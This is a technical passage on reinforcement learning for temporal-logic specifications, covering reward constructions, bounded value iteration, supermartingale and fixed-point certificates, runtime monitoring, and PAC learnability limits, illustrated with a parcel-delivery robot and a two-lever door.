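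In one example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a loose electrical wire blocks the short route between two of them. The robot can try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5, or retrace its steps through the other rooms on every round. If the only objective is a reward for each round, trying to fix the wire has the higher expected discounted reward because it can shorten the rounds. When the Büchi goal takes priority over the reward, Q-learning finds the patrol that avoids the wire.

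An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent writes an a or a b at each step, earns 1 for every a, and has to write b infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, writing a forever would earn 100 but violate the goal. Writing a for 500 steps and b from then on earns about 99.3, and switching later always earns a little more. Hahn and colleagues therefore aim for policies that maximise the satisfaction probability exactly and the reward approximately.

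Their construction splits learning into two phases. In the first, the agent collects its ordinary rewards, and after each step it moves to the second phase with probability 1 minus the discount factor. In the second, the coin toss with parameter ζ at accepting transitions decides whether the agent receives a final reward f. A large enough f gives the Büchi goal priority over the ordinary rewards. If policies can differ by d in discounted reward and the best satisfaction probability exceeds the next best by δ, f must be larger than roughly d/δ, which is 10,000 for d = 100 and δ = 0.01. The right value of f, like that of ζ, depends on probabilities that the agent doesn't know. In nine case studies with up to 1,254 product states, values of f between 10 and 500 were enough, and linear programs with access to the model confirmed the results.

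*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) replaces the discounted reward with a long-run average and proves that its reward machine yields a policy whose average reward is within any chosen ε of the best among policies that maximise the satisfaction probability. The result covers absolute liveness objectives, such as "visit A again and again", which still hold when any finite sequence of steps is added before a satisfying run. In the proof, either no policy has any chance of satisfying the objective or some policy satisfies it with probability 1, so the agent never has to weigh reward against a success probability between 0 and 1. A ban such as "never touch the wet floor" isn't an absolute liveness objective, because adding a single forbidden step at the start would violate it.

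## How is a bound on the satisfaction probability proved?

Test runs can only estimate a satisfaction probability. A policy that fails on average once in 200 runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 600 test runs in a row, and no test run is long enough to show that a policy satisfies an endless task. If we know the transition probabilities, or at least a range for each, we can prove a bound that accounts for every possible run.

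### A lower and an upper estimate

The estimates of value iteration approach the true probability from below, but they don't show how far they are from it. A common rule is to stop when an update changes them by less than some small amount, but they can still be far too low at that point. Suppose each try opens a door with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. A robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1, but the first two estimates are 0.001 and 0.001999. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 would then report about 0.002.

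In bounded value iteration, the upper estimate U starts at 1 everywhere except in dead ends, which a graph search finds and sets to 0. U and the lower estimate L go through the same updates, and the true value always lies between them, so the program can stop once the gap is small enough. For the door that opens with probability 0.8 and jams with probability 0.05, the gap closes quickly:

| Round | L | U |
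|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.9425 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.9414 |
| 4 | 0.9407 | 0.9412 |

For the door that almost never opens, U stays at 1, and L takes about 4,600 rounds to come within 0.01 of U. This is slow, but the program no longer reports a wrong answer.

The upper estimate can also get stuck, as it does in the parcel corridor. Before the pick-up, the robot can drive back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for as long as it likes. The update for cell 2 is

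U(2, waiting) = max { U(1, waiting), 0.9 × U(3, carrying) + 0.1 × 0 }.

The first option has value 1 as long as U(1, waiting) is 1, and U(1, waiting) stays at 1 as long as U(2, waiting) does. Each estimate therefore keeps the other at 1, and neither ever falls to the true value of 0.9.

The two pairs form an end component. The standard remedy, which Palasamudram and colleagues also use, is to merge every maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. This doesn't change the best probability, because the robot can get from any state in the component to any other with probability 1. In the corridor, the merged state has one action left, driving right from cell 2, and its upper estimate drops to 0.9.

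The same method works if we know only a range for each probability. The lower estimate uses the least favourable values in each range, and the upper estimate uses the most favourable. If the robot slides with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, its best chance of delivering the parcel lies between 0.88 and 0.92, whichever model in the range is correct.

### Certificates for finite models

A program can give a wrong result even when its algorithm is correct. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four sources of error in model checkers: bugs, algorithms that turn out to be unsound, rounding errors, and mistakes in outside software such as commercial linear programming solvers. They propose certificates, which are short proofs of the result that a much simpler program can check.

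A certificate for an upper bound assigns a number x(s) to every state s. The checker applies one Bellman update and confirms that no number increases. The true values are the smallest solution of the Bellman equation, so by the Knaster-Tarski theorem, any x that passes this check is at least as large as the true values. In the corridor, x is 0.9 for the two waiting pairs, 1 for the carrying pairs and for done, and 0 for failed. This x passes the check, so no policy succeeds with probability above 0.9.

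A certificate for a lower bound must show both that x doesn't fall on average and that the target can be reached. The first check alone would accept x = 1 for both waiting pairs, because of the same loop that kept the upper estimate high. The certificate therefore includes a second number r(s), which bounds the distance to the target along a path that uses only actions that don't lower x on average. This number must be finite wherever x(s) is positive. With the correct x, the distances from (1, waiting), (2, waiting), (3, carrying) and (2, carrying) are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With x = 1 for the waiting pairs, driving right from cell 2 lowers x from 1 to an average of 0.9, so the path can't include that action. The remaining moves never reach the target, so no finite r meets the condition.

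Such certificates exist for every finite MDP. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the bound holds whenever a certificate passes the check, and they generated a checker from that proof. They also extended the model checker Storm to produce the certificates, and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection for the first time.

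### Supermartingale certificates

A robot with a continuous position and speed has infinitely many states, so no program can store a number for each. A supermartingale certificate replaces the table with a function V. To bound the risk of ever entering an unsafe state under a fixed policy, V has to meet three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of V after one step is at most its current value.

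The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The proof freezes the run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The expected value of V can't rise, so after t steps it is still at most V(s₀). Let p be the probability that the run has become unsafe by then. The unsafe runs contribute at least p × 1 to the expected value, and the others contribute at least 0. So p ≤ V(s₀) for every t, and the bound also holds for an endless run.

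Consider a robot that is n steps from a hazard. Each move takes it one step further away with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3. The function V(n) = (1/2)ⁿ is never negative and equals 1 at the hazard. After one move from n, its expected value is

(2/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ (1/3 + 2/3) = (1/2)ⁿ,

so it doesn't rise. A robot that starts at n = 5 therefore has a risk of at most 1/32, or about 3%. One line of algebra covers infinitely many states.

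Other functions also qualify, such as V(n) = (2/3)ⁿ. Its bound of about 13% is four times as high as the one from (1/2)ⁿ, but it holds for every model in which the chance of moving closer is at most 0.4, because the expected value of V doesn't rise in those models. With (1/2)ⁿ, the third condition fails once that chance exceeds 1/3.

Proving that a robot reaches a target requires a different function, one that is non-negative and falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average at every step until the robot arrives. Because the function can't fall below zero, the robot arrives with probability 1. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts 10 units from the centre of its target and stops within 1 unit of it. Each step moves it 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 and 0.01 back with probability 1/4. The distance to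 the centre is the certificate, since it falls by 0.005 per step on average. At that rate, the expected travel time is about 1,800 steps.

### From safety to every automaton specification

Until 2024, each new type of specification needed its own kind of certificate. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy then found one that covers every LTL formula, as long as the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Their certificate uses a Streett automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (A, B) of sets of states. A run is accepting if, for every pair, it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For each pair, the certificate is a non-negative function on the product that falls by at least ε on average in A outside B, doesn't rise on average outside both sets, and may rise in B. If a run kept visiting A without ever returning to B, the function would have to keep falling on average,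 which is impossible for a non-negative function.

The parcel robot can't have such a certificate, because its best satisfaction probability is 0.9. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to probabilities below 1. It uses two functions on the product of the system and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The first shows that a run stays in a certain region forever with probability at least p. The second shows that, with probability 1, a run either leaves the region or visits accepting states infinitely often. Together they prove a satisfaction probability of at least p, provided that both assume the same move wherever the automaton has a choice.

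Their running example is a random walk on a line. It starts between 2 and 3, each step is uniform between −2 and 1, and the walk freezes if it ever passes 100. The specification requires it to visit the numbers at or below 0 infinitely often. The first function is (5/16)x − 9, which is negative as long as x is below 28.8. It starts at η = −8 or lower, falls by ε = 5/32 per step on average, and its changes lie within an interval of length M = 1. A known theorem bounds the probability that it ever reaches 0 by

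exp(8ηε / M²) = exp(−10) ≈ 0.00005.

While the walk is in this region, the second function falls by 3/8 on average at every step until the walk is at or below 0 again. The walk therefore satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.9999.

Both of these certificates can fail to exist even though the specification holds. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate this with a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a coin that is fair, except while the gambler is in debt, when it is slightly biased towards the casino. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt for ever. But the average time to fall into debt is infinite, so no certificate that has to fall by a fixed ε per step can prove that this happens.

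Their May 2026 result closes the gap. A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. For specifications that hold with probability 1, their certificates are sound and complete. When the true probability p is below 1, they are complete up to any margin ε > 0, meaning that some certificate proves that the probability is at least p − ε.

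The construction divides the task into smaller ones. It uses a region I where the run stays forever with probability at least p − ε and, for each pair (A, B), an absorbing region J from which the chance of returning to A is at most some number below 1. From every state in I, the run must, with probability 1, reach B or J or leave I. In the casino, A is the set of states without debt, B is empty, I contains every state and J is the set of states with debt. If the coin pays out with probability 0.45 while the gambler is in debt, the chance of getting out of debt is at most 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. This bound applies each time the gambler falls into debt, so with probability 1 the gambler gets out only finitely often.

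Completeness here guarantees that a certificate exists but doesn't provide a program to find it. The proof for safety, for example, takes V(s) to be the exact probability of ever becoming unsafe from s, which is the quantity we wanted to bound. The completeness result covers systems with countably many states, which excludes continuous positions. The certificates also apply only to a fixed policy. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues leave open how to automate the search and whether the construction extends to MDPs.

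### Searching for the function

Henzinger and colleagues use a program that searches for a certificate with a template, such as V(x) = a + bx, for each automaton state. The program turns the certificate's conditions into inequalities for the unknown coefficients and passes them to a solver. It can search for a policy in the same way. On a laptop, this took between 0.35 and 172 seconds for eleven combinations of a specification and a one-dimensional random walk, all with linear templates.

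More dimensions and higher degrees cost far more. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization*, use a separate polynomial for each number of steps remaining. The polynomial for i steps, minus some correction terms, is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely within i steps. This gives tighter bounds than a single function for all times. But computing all the polynomials at once for H steps, n state variables and degree d takes time of the order of

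(H + 1)³ × C(n + d, d)³,

where C(n + d, d) is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. At degree 4, that number is 15 for two variables and 495 for eight, so the time grows by a factor of about 36,000. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by almost 800.

Mazouz and colleagues compute one polynomial at a time, each from the one before, so the number of small problems grows only linearly with the horizon. However, the early problems contain no information about where the robot starts, so they may produce good bounds in places the robot never visits. To correct this, the researchers simulate some runs from the starting region and favour high values in the states these runs pass through. On systems with one to eight dimensions, the method scaled much better than solving for all the polynomials at once and proved competitive bounds.

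Neural networks can represent more complicated functions than low-degree polynomials, but they are harder to check. The usual method is a loop:

1. A learner trains one network as the policy and another as the certificate, and penalises violations of the conditions in sampled states.
2. A verifier checks the conditions in all states, for example by dividing the state space into small cells and bounding how much the functions can vary within each.
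3. If a cell fails, the learner adds it to the training data and the loop starts again.

CLAPS, the method for SPECTRL tasks, works this way. The second step is the bottleneck. With 100 cells per dimension, a two-dimensional system has 10,000 cells and an eight-dimensional one has 10¹⁶. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) adds that a single function for all times has to be a large network, and current verification tools handle only simple networks. If the loop never finishes, we learn nothing about the policy, because a different network might have passed.

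### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a function on states, the value function, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that under suitable rewards it contains a certificate. Let the agent earn 1 in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere, and let v be the value function of its policy. The certificate is

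W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − v(s).

The first term is the highest possible value, so W is never negative. As the agent approaches an accepting state, discounting reduces the future reward less, so v rises and W falls. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the agent is three steps from a region where it earns 1 at every step forever, v rises from 7.29 to 8.1, 9 and then 10 as the agent moves there, and W falls from 2.71 to 1.9, 1 and then 0.

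For Büchi conditions, the theorem requires a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1 and an upper limit on the expected wait for the next accepting state. For general Streett pairs, the designer must either know which regions the policy never leaves or use a second scheme that penalizes visits to A, rewards visits to B and discounts only in those states. The ratio of reward to penalty must then be large enough, and the required ratio depends on how often the policy visits A before it next reaches B.

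One doesn't have to verify these assumptions, because any function that meets the certificate's conditions is valid, however it was found. In a 20-by-20 grid with slippery moves, Abate, Contro and colleagues tested a good and a bad policy for each of eight specifications. Every good policy passed and every bad one failed, including a bad policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.83. The model checker PRISM confirmed the results.

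However, they computed the value functions exactly from the known model. A learned value function has errors, and even a tiny error can make the check fail. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the agent is 500 steps from the rewarded region, v rises by only 0.007 on the next step, though it can be as high as 100 elsewhere. No method yet learns certificates from data for automaton specifications in general.

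### Monitoring a certificate after deployment

A certificate's proof applies to a model, and the real robot may slip more often than the model assumes. A single rise in V does not show this, because V only has to fall on average. Giacobbe and colleagues detect real violations with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that V will rise by more than the certificate allows on average.

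For the robot that slips with probability 1/4, a slip has a score of 3/4 and a forward step has a score of −1/4. If the gambler stakes half the current wealth each time, a slip multiplies it by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. When the model is right, the expected factor is 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1, and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. The probability of a false alarm is then at most δ, however long the robot runs. This follows from the same argument as the safety bound, because wealth multiplied by δ starts at δ, never goes below 0, doesn't rise on average and reaches 1 at the alarm.

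If the robot is on a slope where it slips half the time, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per step. Starting from 1, it reaches 100 (the threshold for δ = 0.01) after about 50 steps. But if the robot first crosses 600 steps of flat ground where the model is right, steady betting leaves only about five millionths of the original wealth. The monitor therefore splits its wealth among accounts that start at different times, and some strategies give more weight to recent observations or to nearby states. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the certificate holds.

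### Proofs that a computer has checked

The theorems behind all these methods can also contain mistakes. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum retracts a main result, and a textbook whose second version repairs a major gap in the first. Zhang proved in Lean, another program for checking proofs, that Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1, and that linear temporal difference learning, a method for evaluating a fixed policy, also converges.

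The proof covers finite MDPs with a discount factor below 1 and an agent that explores with one fixed policy. Q-learning can converge in every state only if the agent keeps visiting all of them. A single endless run of the parcel robot doesn't meet this condition, because the robot never leaves the done or failed state once it gets there. The model would have to include the restarts used in training. Zhang's proof doesn't give a rate of convergence.

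Other steps between a formula and a learned policy have computer-checked proofs. In 2019 Brunner, Seidl and Sickert published a translation from LTL to deterministic Rabin automata, verified in Isabelle. Several groups have used Isabelle or Coq, a similar program, to verify value iteration and policy iteration for known MDPs.

The reward schemes in between, including the coin toss at accepting transitions and the two discount factors, still have proofs only on paper. The same is true of the new completeness theorem for certificates and the bounds on how many samples a learner needs. Learning with neural networks has no general convergence proof for a computer to check. Some of these gaps may close soon, since Zhang started without knowing Lean and finished in three months of part-time work with help from language models.

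For a finite model, most of the gaps don't affect the final result. Regardless of how the agent found its policy, one can fix that policy, form the product with the automaton, use Storm to compute a certificate, and run the verified checker on it. One then has to trust only the translation of the formula, the program that builds the product, and the transition probabilities in the model.

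## What can be promised when the transition probabilities are unknown?

A certificate proves a bound for one model, but a learner has only samples. It can use them to estimate a transition probability but never to determine it exactly.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the cost of a single estimate. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, then the share of n independent tries that end in that outcome differs from P by c or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nc²). For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this requires

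n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 tries.

If the parcel robot drives right from cell 2 that many times and slides in a tenth of them, we can be 95% confident that the slide probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11. The robot's best chance of delivering the parcel then lies between 0.89 and 0.91. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tries, while raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only about twice as many.

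An estimate of this kind can't exclude rare outcomes. If the robot's true probability of sliding were one in ten thousand, there would still be about a 16% chance of seeing no slides in 18,400 tries. A risk that small hardly matters for a single delivery, but if the task is to shuttle parcels forever, it reduces the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

### The PAC guarantee

The usual promise for a learner is that it is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Let V(π) be the satisfaction probability of a policy π, and V* the best possible one. A learning algorithm is PAC for a specification if, for every error ε > 0 and every failure probability δ between 0 and 1, there is a number N such that after N sampled transitions, in any MDP, it returns a policy π with

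Pr[V(π) ≥ V* − ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

N can depend on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them and so couldn't work out when to stop. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

PAC guarantees mostly don't exist for LTL. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a formula has a PAC learner if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H labels of a trace always determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. "Deliver within 50 steps" is finitary, but the parcel formula isn't, because a robot that has not delivered by step H may still do so later. Formulas that use "always", "eventually" or "again and again" aren't finitary either, unless the rest of the formula makes those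 operators trivial.

### Two levers

The proof uses two MDPs, which can be illustrated by a robot in front of a closed door with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the door with probability p, and each pull of the other jams it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The two MDPs differ only in which lever opens the door and which jams it. The task is to get the door open eventually, and a robot that always pulls the correct lever succeeds with probability 1, however small p is.

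Under any policy, one of the robot's pulls eventually has an effect. If that pull opens the door in one MDP, it jams the door in the other, so the policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1. Therefore, if ε is below 1/2, no policy can come within ε of the best success probability in both.

Now suppose that none of the learner's N pulls had any effect. Its data are then equally likely in both MDPs, so it can only guess, and in at least one of the MDPs it guesses wrong at least half the time. This happens with probability at least (1 − p)^N, so a PAC learner needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

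N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With p = one in a million and N = 100,000, the chance of seeing a lever do anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 10%. The learner can then guarantee only about a 0.55 probability of being right, barely better than a coin toss. For 95% confidence, it needs at least 2.3 million pulls. Any N the designer fixes in advance will be too small if p is low enough.

Yang and colleagues let the learner try any action in any state without first travelling there, which is more than the usual simulator allows, but the impossibility result still holds. A learner could keep pulling the levers until something happens, and in these two MDPs it would stop with probability 1. But it couldn't determine beforehand how long that would take, and it would never stop if neither lever was connected to anything.

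### From one formula to almost all

The argument extends to every formula that isn't finitary. For the formula "a again and again", suppose the label is {a} while the door is closed and for ever after it opens, but empty for ever after it jams. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when the door opens, except for runs in which no pull ever has an effect, which have probability 0. Learning this task is therefore as hard as learning to open the door.

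The construction works because the trace {a}, {a}, {a}, … satisfies the formula, but after any number of repeats the run can still turn into one that violates it. Yang and colleagues call such a trace uncommittable. In the reverse case, a repeating trace violates the formula, but the run can at any time still turn into one that satisfies it. The empty label repeated for ever is such a trace for the parcel formula.

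The proof that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable trace uses the formula's Rabin automaton. If no accepting cycle has a path to a rejecting one, every trace is settled as soon as it enters an accepting cycle, so the formula is co-safe. Likewise, if no rejecting cycle has a path to an accepting one, the formula is a safety formula, whose violations always show after finitely many steps. A formula with both properties is finitary. The automaton of a non-finitary formula therefore has at least one of these two kinds of path, and the labels along it supply the uncommittable trace.

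Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combine five reward schemes (among them the coin toss at accepting transitions and the two discount factors) with three learning rules. On the lever problem, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, this share rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. Over the same range, the lower bound on the number of samples needed for 90% confidence grows from about 16 to about 1,600. A grid world with sticky cells and traps gave similar results. The experiments show that the dependence on p appears at quite ordinary probabilities.

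### The concurrent theorem on safety

In a related result from the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC learner exists for the class of safety specifications. In their definition, a learner outputs a policy after every step, and it is PAC if, with high probability, at most N of these policies are more than ε worse than the best policy.

Their proof uses two MDPs, each with the same two rooms. The agent can stay in the first room or move to the second, from which it can't return. In one MDP, the first room is always safe and the second turns dangerous with a tiny probability at each step. In the other, the second room is always safe and the first can turn dangerous in the same way. No policy is nearly optimal in both MDPs. Suppose a learner promised to output at most N bad policies. If the tiny probability is small enough, the danger will very likely not appear during the first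 2N + 1 steps, so the learner sees the same data in both MDPs and outputs the same 2N + 1 policies. Each policy is bad in at least one MDP, so more than N of them are bad in one of the two.

This shows that at least one safety specification has no PAC learner. Yang and colleagues find the exact boundary between formulas that have a PAC learner and those that don't by constructing a separate counterexample for each non-finitary formula. The different way of counting matters little, and they note that their proof adapts to it.

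Alur and colleagues also conclude that no PAC learner exists for long-run average rewards, because such rewards can encode safety specifications. The translation from LTL to average rewards by Le, Wagner and colleagues therefore couldn't have led to a PAC learner.

### Adding a deadline

The simplest way out is to make the task finitary. Yang and colleagues build the product with the formula's automaton, give a reward of 1 for reaching acceptance, and apply an algorithm that Dann and others published in 2019 for rewards over a fixed number of steps. Apart from constants and further logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most

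( |S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε ) × log(1/δ),

where |S| is the number of product states, |A| the number of actions and H the deadline. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and |S| grows with it.

A deadline helps because events too rare for the learner to notice are then also too rare to affect the score much. In the lever example, if p is one in a million and the limit is 1,000 pulls, even the correct lever opens the door with a probability of only about 0.001. The wrong lever is therefore within 0.001 of the best, so a learner that guesses meets the guarantee for any ε above 0.001.

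The bound is finite but can be very large. For the parcel task with a deadline of 50 steps, 16 pairs of cell and automaton state, 2 actions and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 360 billion. This is a worst case over all MDPs of that size, and the four-cell corridor needs far fewer samples.

### Discounting built into the logic

A hard deadline isn't necessary if later steps affect the score less and less. In the geometric LTL that Littman and others proposed in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random time. If the expiry probability is 0.1 per step, "eventually reach the goal" allows 10 steps on average. A goal 20 steps away then counts as reached only about one time in eight, even if the robot is certain to get there.

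*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition that is sufficient, but not necessary, for such scores to be PAC-learnable. The objective must be uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can then cut each run off at H and treat the rest as error. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the amount of computation is bounded too. LTL scores a run as 0 or 1, so an LTL objective is uniformly continuous only if it is finitary.

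The paper applies the condition to geometric LTL, discounted reward machines and the scheme with two discount factors, none of which had a known PAC guarantee before. For the two-discount scheme with γ = 0.99999, events after step H can change the total by at most γ^H, which falls below 0.01 only after about 460,000 steps. The sample bound contains the cube and the fourth power of the horizon, so this guarantee is of little practical use.

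The guarantee also covers only the discounted score. Discounting makes the objective learnable, but the discounted score ranks policies correctly only if the discount factors exceed a threshold the learner doesn't know.

### A known minimum transition probability

One can also keep the specification and assume something about the environment. In 2019 Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger gave a PAC algorithm for reachability that requires a lower bound p on the minimum transition probability. With this bound, the learner can eventually conclude that it has seen every possible outcome of an action, because the chance of missing any given one in n tries is at most (1 − p)^n. Getting this chance below 0.001 takes 688 tries for p = 0.01 and 6.9 million for p = one in a million. The learner can then identify end components with high confidence, the step in which a missed transition would do the most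 damage.

It must also estimate the probabilities themselves. Palasamudram and colleagues adapt the 2019 analysis and derive a sufficient number of samples for each relevant transition,

s ≥ 32 ln(2/δ_P) r² / (ε² p^(2r)),

where δ_P is the failure probability allowed for one transition. The number r is large enough that the best chance of success within r steps is at most ε/4 below the best chance with unlimited time. The exponent 2r arises because an action can have up to 1/p outcomes, so in the worst case the analysis lets the error grow by a factor of 1/p at every step. For the parcel corridor, with p = 0.1, r = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ_P = 0.01, the formula gives 150 billion samples per transition. Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,400 tries to estimate the slide ten times more precisely. The bound proves that finitely many samples suffice, but nobody would use it to plan an experiment.

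The assumed p doesn't have to be exact, but if it is too high, the guarantee no longer holds. A value that is too low only wastes samples. Designers can sometimes derive a safe value, for example when the environment is a program that uses a random number generator with known settings. For a physical robot, it is much harder to rule out transitions with a probability below, say, one in ten thousand.

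Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can also run for a fixed time, then return a policy and the error bound ε it can guarantee. Yang and colleagues point out that ε may be 1, in which case the bound is uninformative.

### Time as an assumption

Other guarantees assume a limit on how long the relevant events take. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time T, which is roughly how long a finite run must be before it matches, with high probability, the behaviour that the infinite run repeats forever. Its algorithm, ω-PAC, handles every LTL formula with a number of samples polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The paper's experiments suggest that fewer samples are needed than the bound requires.

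For reaching a target, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee proposed a different measure in 2024, the expected conditional distance. It is the average number of steps to the target, counting only runs that get there. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses it for games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other to prevent it, and an MDP is such a game without the opponent. If L is an upper bound on this distance under suitable optimal play, the learner can stop every run after

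H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps and lose at most ε/2 of the success probability. By Markov's inequality, at most a share L/H of the successful runs takes longer than H, and L/H is less than ε/2. The learner then applies any PAC algorithm for a fixed horizon with the remaining tolerance of ε/2, so its sample bound is the fixed-horizon bound for this H. In the parcel corridor the best policy delivers in three moves whenever it succeeds, so L = 3, and for ε = 0.05 the horizon is 160 steps.

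Fu and Topcu had already published a PAC algorithm for LTL in 2014. It assumes that the learner knows which transitions are possible, and its sample bound depends on how long the MDP takes to settle into a steady state. Knowing the possible transitions solves the lever problem without any pulls, but it isn't enough in general. If one lever can both open the door and jam it, each about once in a million pulls, the learner must see many of these events to estimate which is more common, and that takes millions of pulls.

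In the lever problem, each of the numerical assumptions amounts to knowing roughly how small p is. If p is one in a million, the minimum transition probability is also one in a million, the expected conditional distance is a million steps, and a run takes about 2.3 million steps to settle with probability 0.9. The learner can use any of these assumptions to work out how long it has to look for the rare event, though the event is no easier to find. A designer should pick whichever quantity is easiest to bound in the given environment. For a factory robot, a ten-minute upper bound on the average length of a successful run is probably easier to defend than a lower bound on the smallest transition probability.

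### Optimal in the limit

If none of these quantities is available, a learning algorithm can still guarantee convergence in the limit, meaning that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of its successive policies approach the best possible value. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm does this for all of LTL, and Le and colleagues settled the question in 2024 with an average-reward method.

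Palasamudram and colleagues reach the limit by a more direct route, for the task of reaching a target. If a PAC learner needs a lower bound on the minimum transition probability, and the bound is unknown, the learner can guess one and keep lowering the guess. Their algorithm works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k, and aims for an error of at most 1/2^k with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. Each stage has four steps:

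1. Simulate the MDP many times, mostly with the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but with a fixed probability of choosing at random at each step. A run ends when it reaches the target or appears to be stuck in an end component.
2. Compute a cautious estimate of each transition probability, which is the observed share minus the margin from Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Merge the end components and run bounded value iteration. The probability that the cautious estimates leave unassigned counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.
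4. Return the policy that is best in this partial model.

The early stages may go wrong because the guess is too high. But 1/2^k eventually drops below the true minimum, and from then on each stage has a PAC guarantee. As in the proof for the coin toss at accepting transitions, there is a gap between the best and next-best success probabilities of deterministic memoryless policies. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, one of these policies that is within 1/2^k of the best must be optimal.

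The failure probabilities (here 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) have a finite sum, as in the method of Le and colleagues. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy learned after the last failure is optimal.

In the parcel corridor, the smallest transition probability is 0.1, so the guess is low enough once it reaches 1/16 at stage 4. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and every worse deterministic memoryless policy with probability 0, so the gap is also large enough. The failure probabilities from stage 4 onwards are 1/16, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 1/8. So with probability at least 7/8, every stage from the fourth onwards returns an optimal policy.

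The robot can't tell that stage 4 is special. Its upper and lower bounds are reliable only if the current guess is low enough, and it never finds out whether that is so. Palasamudram and colleagues do prove a lower bound on the gap,

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities of any one action. For a model with 16 states, 2 actions and probabilities in tenths, this is about 10⁻⁹³, and 1/2^k falls below it at stage 309. Someone who knew D could thus name a stage after which the policies are optimal, but it would be hundreds of stages too late.

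### How the staged algorithm performed

The proof requires a number of simulations that Palasamudram and colleagues call "astronomically large". Their program instead uses a number that grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far. It also replaces the computationally demanding test for end components with a rule of thumb, so the proof doesn't cover the program as they ran it.

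They tested the algorithm on nine models from a standard verification benchmark, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The success probability of the learned policies settled after a median of two stages and was within about 0.01 of the known optimum on every model. The number of samples ranged from 55 on a model with 7 states to 569 million on a network protocol model with 1,038 states. On the largest model, with 27,766 states, the algorithm visited only 3.9% of the states before it had a policy that always succeeds.

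Good policies appeared much earlier than proof that they were good. On a model of the dining philosophers, a textbook problem about sharing resources, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so someone who stopped at stage 2 could not have known that the policy was optimal.

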